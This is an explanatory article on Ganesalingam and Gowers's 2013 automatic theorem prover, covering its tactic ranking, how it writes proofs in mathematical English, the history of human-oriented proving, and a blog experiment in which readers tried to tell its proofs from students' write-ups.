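# Ganesalingam and Gowers's automatic theorem prover with human-style output

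## What the program is and why it was built

An automatic theorem prover is a computer program that searches for a proof of a given statement without human help. In 2013 the linguist and computer scientist Mohan Ganesalingam and the mathematician Timothy Gowers described one in *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output*. Their program proves simple results, mostly about metric spaces, and writes the proofs in ordinary mathematical English. For example, it proves that if f is a continuous function and U is an open set, then f⁻¹(U), the set of points that f sends into U, is also open. That proof is eight sentences long and ends "Therefore, setting δ = θ, we are done."

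A metric space is a set with a distance d(x,y) between any two points. The number line is a metric space, with the difference between two numbers as their distance. A set A is open if every point x in A has some margin δ > 0 such that all points within distance δ of x are also in A. The numbers strictly between 0 and 10 form an open set, in which the point 8 has a margin of 2. Adding 10 makes the set no longer open, because any margin around 10 includes numbers above 10, which are outside the set. A function f is continuous if f(y) stays as close to f(x) as one likes, provided y is close enough to x. For f(x) = 2x, keeping y within 1 of 4 keeps f(y) within 2 of f(4) = 8.

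The proof that f⁻¹(U) is open starts with a point x of f⁻¹(U), so f(x) lies in U. Since U is open, f(x) has a margin η. The next sentence of the proof is about what is still missing, a δ > 0 such that every y within δ of x lies in f⁻¹(U). A point y lies in f⁻¹(U) if f(y) lies in U, which is true whenever f(y) is within η of f(x). Because f is continuous, there is a θ such that f(y) is within η of f(x) for every y within θ of x, so δ can be θ. With the numbers above, x = 4, f(x) = 8, η = 2 and θ = 1, and f maps every number between 3 and 5 to a number between 6 and 10.

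Ganesalingam and Gowers's program, about 3,300 lines of Haskell, solves no problem beyond the reach of existing provers, as they acknowledge at the outset. They offered its human-style prose as the visible novelty. A less visible one was that the program finds its proofs by steps a mathematician would take.

### The authors and their three weeks of programming

Ganesalingam took a degree in mathematics at Cambridge, then one in Anglo-Saxon, then a doctorate in computer science. His thesis became the book *The Language of Mathematics* (2013), an analysis of how words and symbols in mathematical texts work together. Aberdein, in a 2016 review, highlights its conclusion that resolving the ambiguities in such texts requires knowing what type of object each expression stands for. Ganesalingam and the mathematician Thomas Barnet-Lamb also wrote a program that translates textbook sentences into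 logical notation.

Gowers won the Fields Medal in 1998 for research connecting functional analysis and combinatorics. He had long believed that computers could do at least the easy parts of mathematics without a great leap in artificial intelligence. He was interested in how people find proofs, which published papers tend to hide. In the abstract of a later talk, *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?* (2017), he described himself as following George Pólya, who wrote the best-known books on mathematical problem solving, but with the aim of educating computers.

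Ganesalingam and Gowers designed the program for about three years before they wrote it. They worked largely on a private blog, which grew to more than a million words, and redesigned the program completely at least twice. Typically, a rule would work for every example they had considered, and then they would think of another where it led to something stupid. Late in 2012, Ganesalingam, whose research fellowship was ending and who needed publications, insisted that they write the program. They began in January 2013, had a working prover after ten days, and spent ten more on the part that writes up the proofs.

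Ganesalingam and Gowers emphasized this proportion, arguing that if ten days and rather crude methods could turn the program's steps into passable prose, the steps must already have been close to human ones. The argument has some force, but strictly it shows only that the steps match the units in which mathematicians write, and mathematicians often write up a proof quite differently from the way they found it.

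### Imitating mathematicians or outsearching them

Human-oriented provers are modelled on how mathematicians find proofs, while machine-oriented provers rely on fast, extensive search. The human-oriented approach is older. In 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built the Logic Theory Machine, which many consider the first artificial intelligence program. They watched themselves proving theorems and programmed the rules of thumb they were using. The machine proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics.

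Robinson introduced resolution in *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* (1965). He pointed out that logicians had always kept each step of a deduction small enough for a person to grasp at once, and that a computer does not need this limit. Resolution uses a single rule. Every statement is first rewritten as a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. The rule then derives "Q or R" from "P or Q" and "not P or R". To prove a theorem, the computer adds the theorem's negation to the assumptions and applies the rule until it reaches a contradiction. When the statements contain variables, the computer must also find substitutions that make an alternative in one list the negation of an alternative in the other.

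The resolution rule alone is enough for all of first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists", and it was far more effective than earlier methods. But it has no counterpart in the way people reason, and Ganesalingam and Gowers note that people often find resolution proofs difficult or impossible to follow.

Most of the field adopted resolution. Woody Bledsoe, at the University of Texas, tried it but turned away from it. In 1972 he and his students Boyer and Henneman took an existing prover, replaced its resolution component with something closer to a mathematician's technique, and got it to prove that the limit of a product is the product of the limits. Five years later he wrote that resolution had run into enormous difficulty with problems that people find easy. His group shrank when funding for the subject dried up. Ganesalingam and Gowers think this is why the tradition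 faded, and they see no sign in his papers that the ideas had run out. Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore continued part of the tradition in a family of provers that engineers still use to verify software and hardware. These provers work through a fixed ranking of methods, called the "waterfall", and the 2013 program has a very similar structure.

EQP, a machine-oriented prover, solved an open research problem. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins conjectured that the equation n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x, together with the rules for reordering and regrouping sums, is enough to give Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Robbins could not prove it, and the logician Alfred Tarski and his students later worked on it too. EQP found the decisive proof on 10 October 1996, as McCune (1996) reported in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*. It derived a condition that another researcher, Winker,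 had already shown by hand to be sufficient. The successful search took about eight days. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Robbins equation*, it came at the end of fourteen multi-day searches with various settings, which took about five weeks of computer time altogether.

EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture was an awkward precedent for anyone about to build a human-oriented prover. Ganesalingam and Gowers acknowledged the worry that proving theorems might be like playing chess, where brute force beats a grandmaster's feel for patterns. They replied that the Robbins proof is unusual because it is a string of somewhat arbitrary steps, with no sign along the way that the end is getting nearer. Most proofs that mathematicians find have a main difficulty and an idea that gets round it, often through an intermediate statement that the mathematician reached by guessing, failing and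 working out why the guess failed. They argued that human methods ought to do better on proofs like these. That expectation is reasonable, but in 2013 they had no result from a human-oriented prover comparable to EQP's.

### Why they chose the human way

Ganesalingam and Gowers built the program partly because most mathematicians ignored theorem provers, whose proofs tend to be long, low-level and in an unfamiliar language, and mainly confirm something the user already believes. The two researchers argued that mathematicians want an explanation from a proof. Otherwise, it would be hard to see why people value a second proof of a known theorem, or why they keep looking for a proof of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) when the evidence for it is already overwhelming.

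Ganesalingam and Gowers wanted a prover that takes problems and gives solutions in everyday mathematical language, produces arguments a good mathematician might give, and becomes stronger when someone adds facts, without changes to its code. The 2013 program only partly meets these goals. Its user still has to type formal expressions such as open(preimage(f,U)), and its stock of facts was too small to show whether adding more would help or overwhelm it.

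Their other reason was the difficulty of search. A hard problem leads to further problems, which lead to others in turn. If a prover has ten possible steps at every stage, there are a million ways to take six steps and ten billion ways to take ten. People somehow avoid this runaway growth, which is called the combinatorial explosion. Ganesalingam and Gowers concluded that nobody is likely to build a prover that finds long, many-layered proofs without understanding how people find them. Alan Bundy, who led a human-oriented group in Edinburgh, had similarly argued that crude shortcuts bring quick progress and then deadlock, while the benefits of understanding come later.

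To show what one can learn by watching closely, Ganesalingam and Gowers revisited a program that Reiter devised in the 1970s. One of its test problems comes from group theory. A group is a set with a multiplication, an identity element e that leaves every element unchanged under multiplication, and an inverse x⁻¹ for each element x, with xx⁻¹ = e. Suppose S is a subset of a group and contains xy⁻¹ whenever it contains x and y. The task is to prove that S contains the inverse of each of its elements.

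Given an element b of S, Reiter's program works backwards from the goal of showing that b⁻¹ is in S. It needs an x and a y such that x is in S, y is in S and xy⁻¹ = b⁻¹, and it handles these conditions in that order. The only element known to be in S is b, so it sets x = b and then y = b. That leaves the equation bb⁻¹ = b⁻¹. Before looking for a proof, the program checks this equation in a small concrete group, finds that it fails there, and backtracks, undoing its steps and trying others. This time it starts with the equation xy⁻¹ = b⁻¹ and solves it with x = e and y = b. It then has to show that e is in S, which follows because bb⁻¹ = e.

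A mathematician would probably not make that wrong guess. People tend to satisfy the hardest condition first, since whatever meets it often meets the easier ones too, or nearly does. They would also reject bb⁻¹ = b⁻¹ without needing a test group, because it simplifies to b = e and their working assumption is that a simple general statement is false unless it is obviously true. They might also reason forwards. Since b is the only known element of S, the property of S can be applied in only one way, which shows that e is in S. Taking such a step does no harm even before they know how it will help, and here it makes the rest easy.

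Reiter's program still solved the problem efficiently, and its one wrong turn added almost no work. Ganesalingam and Gowers bet that habits like these would matter on problems where wrong turns multiply, which a three-condition exercise cannot test.

Ganesalingam and Gowers barred large searches and complicated calculations, even though computers do them well, in the hope that the restriction would force them to discover better techniques while the problems were still simple. But people do search and backtrack when a problem is hard, and nobody could say exactly how they keep this under control. Ganesalingam and Gowers put the question off by confining themselves to routine problems, which "a good human mathematician will typically solve easily without backtracking". The theorem about f⁻¹(U) is an example. A program that imitates people should not need to backtrack on such problems either,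 so theirs never does, and it stops when it has no step left to take. The definition of a routine problem is informal and depends on a judgement about what good mathematicians find easy.

### What they claimed

Ganesalingam and Gowers made three claims for the program, with different degrees of confidence. They claimed that its prose is hard to distinguish from a mathematician's, which they tested on readers of Gowers's blog. They also claimed that it finds its proofs in a human way, and that it could not write as it does if it did not "mirror very closely the way that human mathematicians think". They recognized that a program might instead find a proof by a thoroughly inhuman search and then produce a polished text that hid the search. They therefore required the text to report the program's own steps in the order it took them.

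Ganesalingam and Gowers saw this program as the first in a series, and hoped that later ones would solve problems that no fully automatic prover had yet solved. Gowers made a stronger claim in the abstract of his own lecture, *What are the prospects for automatic theorem proving?* He wrote that the field seemed to have reached an impasse for a certain class of problems, and that a return to the human-oriented approach would be essential to get beyond it.

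The 2013 version of the paper called the program a "problem solver" in its title, but the version published in the *Journal of Automated Reasoning* in 2016 was titled *A Fully Automatic Theorem Prover with Human-Style Output*. The 2013 version gave many pages to the history of human-oriented proving and the case for its long-term advantages. The journal version cuts the history to a few paragraphs and puts the human-style prose first. Ganesalingam and Gowers explain there that they found no way to add such prose to an existing prover, so they had to restrict the program to methods a person would use, which makes any given problem harder for it to solve. They still hoped for more powerful successors. They also still thought that attention to small technical difficulties of this kind is a good way to find out how mathematicians avoid the combinatorial explosion, but they now described this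 view as somewhat speculative.

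## How the program finds a proof

The program keeps a list of assumptions, which it may use, and a list of targets, which it still has to prove. For the theorem that the intersection of two open sets is open, it starts with the assumptions "A is open" and "B is open" and the target "A ∩ B is open", where A ∩ B is the set of points in both A and B. Each step changes one or both lists, and the program has proved the theorem when no target is left.

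Ganesalingam and Gowers call each type of step a tactic. They gave the program 27 tactics, ranked in a waterfall like Boyer and Moore's. The program goes down the ranking until it finds a tactic it can use, applies it and starts again from the top. It never backtracks, so if it cannot use any tactic, it stops with the problem unsolved. The lists at that point usually show which fact it lacked. Because the program does no searching, it takes less than a millisecond on the eight test problems that come with its code.

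### One list of assumptions

Many provers split a problem with two targets into two separate problems, each with its own copy of the assumptions. Ganesalingam and Gowers kept a single list of assumptions for both targets, because a mathematician has one set of known facts and often reasons from it before knowing which target the result will help prove. With separate copies, the program would have to repeat that reasoning for each target.

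A single list of assumptions can cause mistakes, though. Suppose the program has the assumption that every element of A is in D, and has to prove that every element of A is in C and that D is not empty. For the first target, it takes an arbitrary element x of A and tries to show that x is in C. If it added "x is in A" to the common list, it could deduce that x is in D and therefore that D is not empty, which does not follow if A is empty. To prevent this, the program puts the argument about x in a box, a smaller problem with its own assumption (x is in A) and its own target (x is in C). The program can use the common assumptions inside the box, but it cannot use the box's assumption outside.

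The program also attaches tags to statements. These tags have no logical meaning. They record, for instance, which statements the program has already used together, so that it does not repeat a step.

### What the library contains

The user gives the program a library with four kinds of data. Results are known facts, such as that a closed set contains the limit of any convergent sequence of its points. Expansions are definitions that the program can substitute for a term such as "open". Rewriting rules cover changes that a mathematician makes without comment, such as writing f(g(x)) for (f ∘ g)(x). Constructions are objects with properties that a proof may require. For example, if the program needs a number no greater than either a or b, it can use min{a, b}.

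How the user words a result matters. The library has four versions of the rule that a < b and b < c give a < c, one for each way of choosing between < and ≤, because mathematicians use all four without thinking and a proof that derived one from another would look strange. Textbooks state the triangle inequality as d(x,z) ≤ d(x,y) + d(y,z), which means that going from x to z by way of y is never shorter than going directly. Ganesalingam and Gowers found a different form more useful for the program, namely that if d(x,y) < α, d(y,z) < β and α + β ≤ γ, then d(x,z) < γ. Students learn the first form and soon use it as if it were the second. Ganesalingam and Gowers could think of mechanical ways to make this change, but did not understand how people make it. The user therefore does a little of the program's thinking by supplying the second form, and also has to choose the library's contents to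 suit each problem.

### The waterfall

The ranking, in the order of the program's own code, is as follows.

| Rank | Group | What the tactics do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Removal | Remove proved targets, then assumptions that are used up |
| 5–11 | Tidying | Put statements into a more convenient form; mark a target as proved if it matches an assumption |
| 12 | Applying | Reason forwards from assumptions |
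| 13 | Applying | Reason forwards with a library result |
| 14–15 | Applying | Expand an assumption, if its definition supplies an object or is elementary |
| 16 | Applying | Reason backwards from a target, using an assumption |
| 17 | Applying | Reason backwards from a target, using a library result |
| 18–19 | Applying | Expand a target, if its definition is elementary or begins with "for every" |
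| 20 | Applying | Find an existing object that can take the place of a metavariable |
| 21 | Applying | Use a rewriting rule |
| 22–23 | Metavariables | Turn an object that a target asks for into a metavariable |
| 24 | Metavariables | Expand a target whose definition begins with "there exists" |
| 25 | Metavariables | Start reasoning as if the metavariable had a value |
| 26–27 | Equality | Replace one of two equal things by the other |

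Forwards reasoning adds to the assumptions. If x is in A and every element of A is in B, the program adds "x is in B". Backwards reasoning changes a target. If the target is "x is in B" and the assumptions include "every element of A is in B", the program can replace the target with "x is in A". Tidying includes the step that mathematicians express as "let x be an element of A", which turns the target "every element of A is in C" into the assumption "x is in A" and the target "x is in C".

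An expansion is elementary if it introduces no "for every" or "there exists". For example, replacing "x is in A ∩ B" with "x is in A and x is in B" is elementary. The assumption "A is bounded" expands to "there exists a number M such that no element of A is larger than M in size", which gives the program a new object, M, to work with. The definition of "A is open" begins with "for every x in A". The program expands "A is open" when it is a target, but no tactic in the ranking expands it when it is an assumption. The program can still reason with such an assumption by looking up the definition without writing it out.

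### Safe steps before dangerous ones

Ganesalingam and Gowers explain most of the ranking by the informal principle that safe tactics come before dangerous ones, which Boyer and Moore had also followed. A tactic is safe if it is unlikely to lead to a dead end or to a step that isn't used in the final proof. Tidying is safe because it adds new options without removing any.

Expanding a definition is riskier, because the program cannot turn a definition back into the term it defines. Suppose it knows that X is a complete metric space and that a sequence in X is Cauchy, meaning that its terms eventually all lie as close together as one likes. Every Cauchy sequence in a complete space converges by definition, so the program can conclude in one step that this one does. It could not take that step if it had already replaced "is Cauchy" with a statement about distances. The program therefore leaves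 most expansions until late. Elementary expansions, and those that supply an object from an assumption, are safer and come earlier.

Ganesalingam and Gowers ranked all forwards reasoning above all backwards reasoning because routine problems seldom contain superfluous facts. Reasoning forwards from a large number of facts can produce many conclusions, most of them useless. They cite psychological research suggesting that people also prefer to work forwards when it is safe, though apparently more for style than for effectiveness. The ranking also keeps the program from switching direction too often, which would make the proof badly written. Within each direction, the program tries assumptions before library results because they are more likely to be relevant.

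Ganesalingam and Gowers already knew of a routine problem where this went wrong, which was to show that the intersection of two subgroups H and K is also a subgroup. A subgroup is a group within a larger group, so it contains the inverse of each of its elements. At one point the program has two elements x and y of H ∩ K and has to show that xy is in H ∩ K. Ganesalingam and Gowers reported in 2013 that nothing stopped it from making "silly" deductions here, such as that x⁻¹ is in H. They considered banning steps that create new terms like x⁻¹, and switching to backwards reasoning whenever there are many forwards steps to choose from. The version described in 2016 applies the ban to forwards steps that use the library. They did not regard the matter as settled, since mathematicians sometimes create new terms in this way, even in fairly easy problems.

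### Steps that logic allows and the program does not take

Every tactic is logically valid, but Ganesalingam and Gowers left out many valid steps because a mathematician would never take them. Some of these steps are too small. Fermat's little theorem says that if p is prime and a is not a multiple of p, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. Since 997 is prime and 3 is not a multiple of 997, a mathematician concludes at once that 3⁹⁹⁶ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 997. Many provers would first derive the statement "if 997 is prime and 3 is not a multiple of 997, then 3⁹⁹⁶ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 997", which looks odd in a proof. The 2013 program, like the mathematician, applies a general rule to a particular case in a single step.

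Backwards steps have a stricter limit. If the target is S and, by some rule, P, Q and R together imply S, the program works backwards with that rule only when two of the three are already assumptions, so that the third becomes its only new target. For example, if the target is that A ∩ B is open, A is already assumed to be open, and the library contains the theorem that the intersection of two open sets is open, the program can set out to prove that B is open. Replacing S with all three targets would be logically valid, but Ganesalingam and Gowers wanted to prevent a combinatorial explosion. They call the limit a crude test of whether a rule is likely to be the right one. People sometimes break this limit, and the researchers could not say when they do so.

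A mathematician who writes "let ε > 0" thinks of ε as positive from the start. The program therefore records in the variable's type that ε is a positive number, instead of listing positivity as an assumption. This helps it choose relevant steps, because a library result is probably useful if several of its conditions match the assumptions, but the presence of a positive number doesn't suggest that a result is useful.

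Removing assumptions is the most unusual of these features. Mathematicians often stop thinking about a fact when they sense that they no longer need it. The program removes an assumption only after using it, and only if the assumption either contains a variable that appears nowhere else or can no longer be combined with any other statement. Suppose the program has used "x is in A" and "every element of A is in B" to show that x is in B. It is not allowed to apply the same rule to x again, which also prevents endless loops, so it removes "x is in A" unless that assumption can still be combined with another statement.

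Removing facts makes no difference to the program's performance. Ganesalingam and Gowers included this step to model how people think, and because they saw it as an easy case of the hard problem of how people tell which facts are relevant. The program's success is therefore no evidence that people discard facts at the same moments. The researchers knew of one case where the timing differs. When the program proves that a closed subset of a complete space is complete, it keeps the assumption that a sequence is Cauchy long after a mathematician would have stopped thinking about it.

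### Putting off a choice

Proving a target often requires finding an object, such as a δ with a certain property. Mathematicians usually prefer to simplify the problem until a suitable δ is obvious. If that fails, they pretend to have chosen δ, carry on with the proof and see what conditions δ has to satisfy. The program does the same with a metavariable, a placeholder for an object it will choose later. Because people treat this as a last resort, the tactics that create metavariables come near the bottom of the ranking.

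Metavariables come in two kinds, which Ganesalingam and Gowers mark with a diamond and a bullet. A diamond on a variable δ means that the program is looking for δ. It has set aside the words "there exists a δ" and can work on the rest of the target, but it does not yet reason from assumptions that mention δ. A bullet means that the program treats δ as already chosen and can use those assumptions too. The difference is logically unimportant, but the researchers introduced it because mathematicians think and write differently in the two situations.

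The program also has to record what δ must not depend on. To show that a set is open, one needs to find, for each point x in the set, a single δ that works for every y within δ of x. If δ could depend on y, one could always choose δ to be half the distance from x to y. Then no y other than x would be within its δ of x, so there would be nothing to check and every set would count as open.

### The intersection of two open sets

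The proof that A ∩ B is open uses most of these tactics. A could be, for example, the numbers between 0 and 1, B the numbers between 0.5 and 2, and x the number 0.7, but the program works only with the letters.

1. It cannot reason from "A is open" and "B is open" alone, so it expands the target. It then takes a point x, with the assumption that x is in A ∩ B. The new target is that there exists a δ such that every y with d(x,y) < δ is in A ∩ B.
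2. Metavariables rank low, so it first does what it can with the assumptions. It replaces "x is in A ∩ B" by "x is in A" and "x is in B".
3. Since A is open and x is in A, there is an η such that every u with d(x,u) < η is in A. In the example η = 0.3, the distance from 0.7 to 1. The program removes "A is open" and "x is in A" as used up.
4. In the same way it obtains a θ for B. In the example θ = 0.2, the distance from 0.7 to 0.5. A person would write "similarly" here, but the program cannot recognize the symmetry and goes through all the steps again.
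5. It has no other step left, so it makes δ a diamonded metavariable. This creates a box with the assumption d(x,y) < δ and the target that y is in A ∩ B.
6. It splits this target into "y is in A" and "y is in B".
7. It reasons backwards. Every point within η of x is in A, so it replaces "y is in A" by d(x,y) < η. Likewise, it replaces "y is in B" by d(x,y) < θ. It then removes the two assumptions it has just used.
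8. The only assumption left is d(x,y) < δ, which it cannot use while δ has a diamond. It changes the diamond to a bullet.
9. The library contains the rule that a < b and b ≤ c give a < c. Since d(x,y) < δ, the target d(x,y) < η will follow if δ ≤ η, so δ ≤ η becomes the new target. The program keeps the assumption d(x,y) < δ, because it needs it again to replace d(x,y) < θ by δ ≤ θ.
10. It now needs a positive number that is no greater than η and no greater than θ. The library has a construction for this, δ = min{η, θ}, and no target is left.

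In the example, δ = min{0.3, 0.2} = 0.2, and every number between 0.5 and 0.9 is in both sets. The larger margin would not work, because 0.45 is within 0.3 of 0.7 but is not in B.

The step that looks most like an idea, taking the smaller of the two margins, comes ready-made from the library. The program itself reduces a statement about open sets to two inequalities to which that construction applies, and does so without taking a wrong step.

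### Where the ranking came from

Ganesalingam and Gowers developed the ranking by working through many problems themselves and noting which tactic seemed appropriate at each point. They tested their first guess at a method for choosing tactics on more problems and adjusted it when it led to bad choices. In the 2013 version, they described this as "examining our own reactions to many different problems".

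Ganesalingam and Gowers relied on introspection to judge how mathematicians think. They did not observe a group of mathematicians working on the same kinds of problems and compare their steps with the program's. Both know a great deal about mathematics and its language, but people can be wrong about how they reached a conclusion, and may remember a tidier route than the one they took. What seems natural to Gowers, a Fields medallist, may also differ from what other mathematicians do.

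Ganesalingam and Gowers stressed the principle of safe steps first because a ranking that merely worked on the problems they had tried would not inspire much confidence. They report that the principle suggested an order before they started, and that they did not have to change that order when they tried further problems. This is some evidence that the ranking is more than a fit to a few examples, although they do not say how many further problems they tried. They add that the finer details of the order have little effect on what the program does. If so, we cannot infer from its proofs that people follow this particular order, since a somewhat different one would often lead to the same proof.

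The design shows that general tactics applied in a fixed order, with a small and well-chosen library, can solve some routine problems without any search. A mathematician could also recognize each intermediate state as sensible. So a person could find these proofs this way, but the claim that people actually do rests mainly on the researchers' introspection.

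## How it writes a proof, and whether readers could tell

The program turns each step of a proof into a sentence or two and joins the sentences in the order of the steps. Ganesalingam and Gowers compare this to a mathematician carefully writing down a proof while coming up with it.

This crude method works because short proofs have an unusually simple structure. Each sentence states a fact that follows from the assumptions or from earlier sentences. Mathematicians check a proof one sentence at a time and do not expect a later sentence to justify an earlier one. A program that reports valid steps in order therefore produces sentences in an acceptable order, whereas a program that writes general English has to plan the order and model what its audience knows.

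### From steps to sentences

Each tactic that contributes to the text has a text template with gaps. For forwards reasoning the template is roughly "since [facts], [deduced fact]", and the program fills the gaps with the statements it has just used. It stores these statements in a formal notation but has an idiomatic wording for each, so open(A) becomes "A is open". Where possible it writes "whenever" instead of the stiffer "for all".

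Some tactics produce no text, such as removing a used assumption, splitting a target in two or applying a rewriting rule. The two kinds of metavariable hardly differ in logic, but they produce different sentences. When the program gives δ a diamond, it writes "We would like to find δ > 0" with the required property. When it changes the diamond to a bullet, it writes "Assume now that d(x,y) < δ".

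Joining the templates produces correct but clumsy text. In the proof that A ∩ B is open, one sentence establishes that x is in A, and the next needlessly repeats "x is in A" as a reason. Ganesalingam and Gowers explain the awkwardness with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which is that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more.

The program therefore goes over the text again and edits pairs of neighbouring sentences. It cuts a reason that the reader has just seen, often putting "then" or "therefore" in its place, and it merges sentences that share a beginning. Here are some of its edits to the open-sets proof, where x ∈ A means that x is in A:

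| Joined templates | After editing |
|---|---|
| Since x ∈ A ∩ B, x ∈ A and x ∈ B. | Then x ∈ A and x ∈ B. |
| We know that y ∈ A whenever … We know that y ∈ B whenever … | We know that y ∈ A whenever … and that y ∈ B whenever … |
| Since A is open and x ∈ A, there exists η > 0 … | Therefore, since A is open, there exists η > 0 … |

Ganesalingam and Gowers also adjusted the rules for linking words by trial and error until the text flowed. A run of forwards steps should read as steady progress, while "but" or "now" can signal that the argument has got stuck and is starting from another direction. They did not carefully study when mathematicians choose each word, and the wording is sometimes odd on new problems. The method also cannot yet write up a proof by cases, in which the argument splits into branches, though none of their test problems needed one.

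### Same proof, same words

The write-up is deterministic, so the program always produces the same text for the same proof. This made the write-up quicker to fine-tune, since Ganesalingam and Gowers had only one text per proof to look at. More importantly, nobody could suspect them of running the program many times and publishing the most human-looking result. The drawback is repetition. Most of the program's proofs end with "we are done", while a person who wrote several proofs would vary the wording more.

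Gowers and Ganesalingam could still choose the problems, even though the program is deterministic. They admitted doing so in an April 2013 blog post, *Answers, results of polls, and a brief description of the program*, where they wrote, "we have shown you the output that looks nice".

Ganesalingam and Gowers required a write-up to report the program's own steps in order, and called one that did so faithful. If the program found a short argument after a long search, a faithful write-up would have to include the search. Mathematicians, however, leave out their wrong turns and often present an object that makes the proof work without explaining how they thought of it. Ganesalingam and Gowers accept this, but say it doesn't matter much for their problems, which are so easy that the program takes no wrong turns. An account of how it found the proof is therefore already close to the proof a person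 would write. For harder problems, they planned to produce both a finished proof and a separate account of its discovery.

Faithfulness also lets readers check the program's reasoning, which they could not do if the text described a different argument from the one the program had found. Provers that verify mathematics or computer hardware usually build every proof from axioms by a few trusted rules, which guarantees that the result is correct. The 2013 program offers no such guarantee. Ganesalingam and Gowers instead hold it to the standard for a human mathematician, whose readers must be able to see that each step is sound.

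### Earlier programs that wrote in English

Amy Felty and Dale Miller had already written a program in 1987 that turned formal proofs into readable text. Its proof that there are infinitely many primes is mostly in short English sentences, but two of them begin "By modus ponens, we have". Modus ponens is the rule that P and "if P then Q" together give Q, and mathematicians normally use it without naming it. The proof also contains prime(b) instead of "b is prime".

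In 1999, Holland-Minkley, Barzilay and Constable produced English from the proofs of Nuprl, an interactive prover, which a person guides step by step. Their output is closer to mathematical prose but still visibly mechanical. One proof opens "Consider that a and b are integers" where a mathematician would write "Let a and b be integers", and two of its sentences begin with the same eight words.

Some of these oddities are only a matter of wording, such as Nuprl's "imax", which a programmer could easily replace with "max". Others come from the reasoning itself. The Nuprl proof cites a lemma for the fact that the maximum of three numbers does not depend on how one groups them, which mathematicians use without ever stating it. Better wording would not help there, because the step is too small. Ganesalingam and Gowers compare the difficulty to recovering a readable program from the machine code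 that a computer runs. Translating a program into machine code preserves its logical content but loses the structure that people rely on.

Theorema, a system by Buchberger and colleagues, also aims at proofs that mathematicians can follow. It states one lemma, about numbers a and b with 2b² = a², partly in code. The conclusion appears as "¬coprime[a, b]", where a mathematician would write that a and b are not coprime (they share a factor greater than 1). Theorema's developers were content with output that mathematicians can understand, whereas Ganesalingam and Gowers wanted output that a mathematician might have written.

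In their April 2013 post, Ganesalingam and Gowers at first claimed that, as far as they were aware, nobody had produced human-readable write-ups before. Readers objected within days. One pointed out that Boyer and Moore's provers print readable accounts of their proofs. The researchers replied that these accounts contain a lot of natural language, but mix it with formal language and are much more long-winded than a person would be. Another reader cited the work on Nuprl, which the researchers had not known about and promised to look up. Their paper, which came out a few months later, discusses Nuprl as well as Felty and Miller's program. The examples support a narrower claim, that the program's prose is closer to a mathematician's than earlier output was.

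### Readers who did not know

To find out whether the program's prose could pass as human, Ganesalingam and Gowers asked an undergraduate and a PhD student to write out proofs of five theorems that the program had already proved. They did not tell the students why or ask for especially good write-ups. The five included the theorems that the intersection of two open sets is open, that f⁻¹(U) is open if f is continuous and U is open, and that applying one continuous function after another gives a continuous function.

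One volunteer proved the converse of the theorem about f⁻¹(U), so that he could treat a function as continuous whenever f⁻¹(U) is open for every open U. This let him prove the theorem about applying f and then g in one line. If U is open, so is g⁻¹(U), and therefore so is f⁻¹(g⁻¹(U)), the set of points that the combined function sends into U. The researchers asked him to rewrite this proof in terms of distances, because they wanted the write-ups to differ only in style.

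Both volunteers also often used open balls. The open ball B_δ(x) is the set of all points within δ of x, so one can write "B_δ(x) lies in A ∩ B" instead of "every y with d(x,y) < δ lies in A ∩ B". Ganesalingam and Gowers considered having the program redo its proofs with open balls, but decided that changing its output after seeing the human proofs would be cheating. They had already made one human proof more like the program's, though, so the test is little evidence of whether a mathematician would have chosen the program's argument.

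Gowers put the fifteen write-ups on his blog on 25 March 2013, using dice to choose the order for each problem. He asked readers to comment on them and score them for clarity and style, but did not mention a program. The mathematics news site The Aperiodical passed on the call in *Gowers needs you for an experiment concerning mathematical writing*. Gowers held back all comments until the test was over so that readers would not influence each other.

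Nobody voiced any suspicion that a program had written some of the proofs. But readers had no reason to be suspicious, and when Gowers revealed the ruse on 2 April, he pointed out that failing to notice a difference is not the same as being unable to detect it. Still, the result shows that the program's prose was not strange enough to make an unprepared reader wonder about its origin. The samples from Felty and Miller's program and from Nuprl probably would have made readers suspicious.

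Many readers disliked the program's proofs, and on most of the problems they preferred the human ones, although they were hard on those as well. Ganesalingam and Gowers single out three criticisms:

- The proofs were unwieldy without open balls. The researchers replied that they could give the program a library with definitions in terms of open balls.
- After unpacking a target, the program did not state what it now had to prove, as several of the human write-ups did. The researchers could add a sentence beginning "We need to show that".
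- The program spelt out how it found objects such as δ = min{η, θ}. This would be harder to change, and they intended to deal with it in the planned finished proofs, which would announce the value of δ at the start.

Ganesalingam and Gowers concluded that none of the criticisms pointed to anything fundamentally non-human in the program's reasoning. That seems right for the first two, but the third fits their conclusion less well, because readers disliked a direct result of the text's faithfulness to the order of discovery. Mathematicians often state δ at the start of a proof even though they worked it out last. Even on easy problems, a text that follows the order of discovery can therefore differ noticeably from the one readers want.

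### Readers who knew

The researchers had misled their readers once and felt obliged to give them a second chance. In the post of 2 April, Gowers explained that the undergraduate, the PhD student and the program had each proved all five theorems, and he asked readers to vote on which write-ups were the program's. For each of the three write-ups, voters could say that it was definitely the program's or that they thought so but were not certain, and a seventh option was to say they had no idea. Gowers had copied out all the write-ups by hand for the blog, so he warned voters that a typo did not prove that the author was human.

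The polls closed on 14 April, and The Aperiodical's *Results of Gowers’ mathematical writing experiment* reported the outcome to readers who had followed the first test. The votes were as follows, with the "definitely" and "not certain" answers added together:

| Problem | Program | Undergraduate | PhD student | No idea | Total | Share for the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A ∩ B is open) | 628 | 279 | 222 | 131 | 1,260 | 50% |
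| 2 (f⁻¹(U) is open) | 273 | 117 | 44 | 42 | 476 | 57% |
| 3 | 161 | 105 | 63 | 48 | 377 | 43% |
| 4 | 161 | 79 | 44 | 38 | 322 | 50% |
| 5 | 225 | 65 | 29 | 49 | 368 | 61% |

On every problem, voters picked out the program's write-up more often than the one time in three expected from guessing among the three, so its proofs were distinguishable from the human ones. The last column understates the voters' accuracy because the totals include people who had no idea. Among those who chose a write-up, the share who chose correctly ranged from 49% on Problem 3 to 71% on Problem 5.

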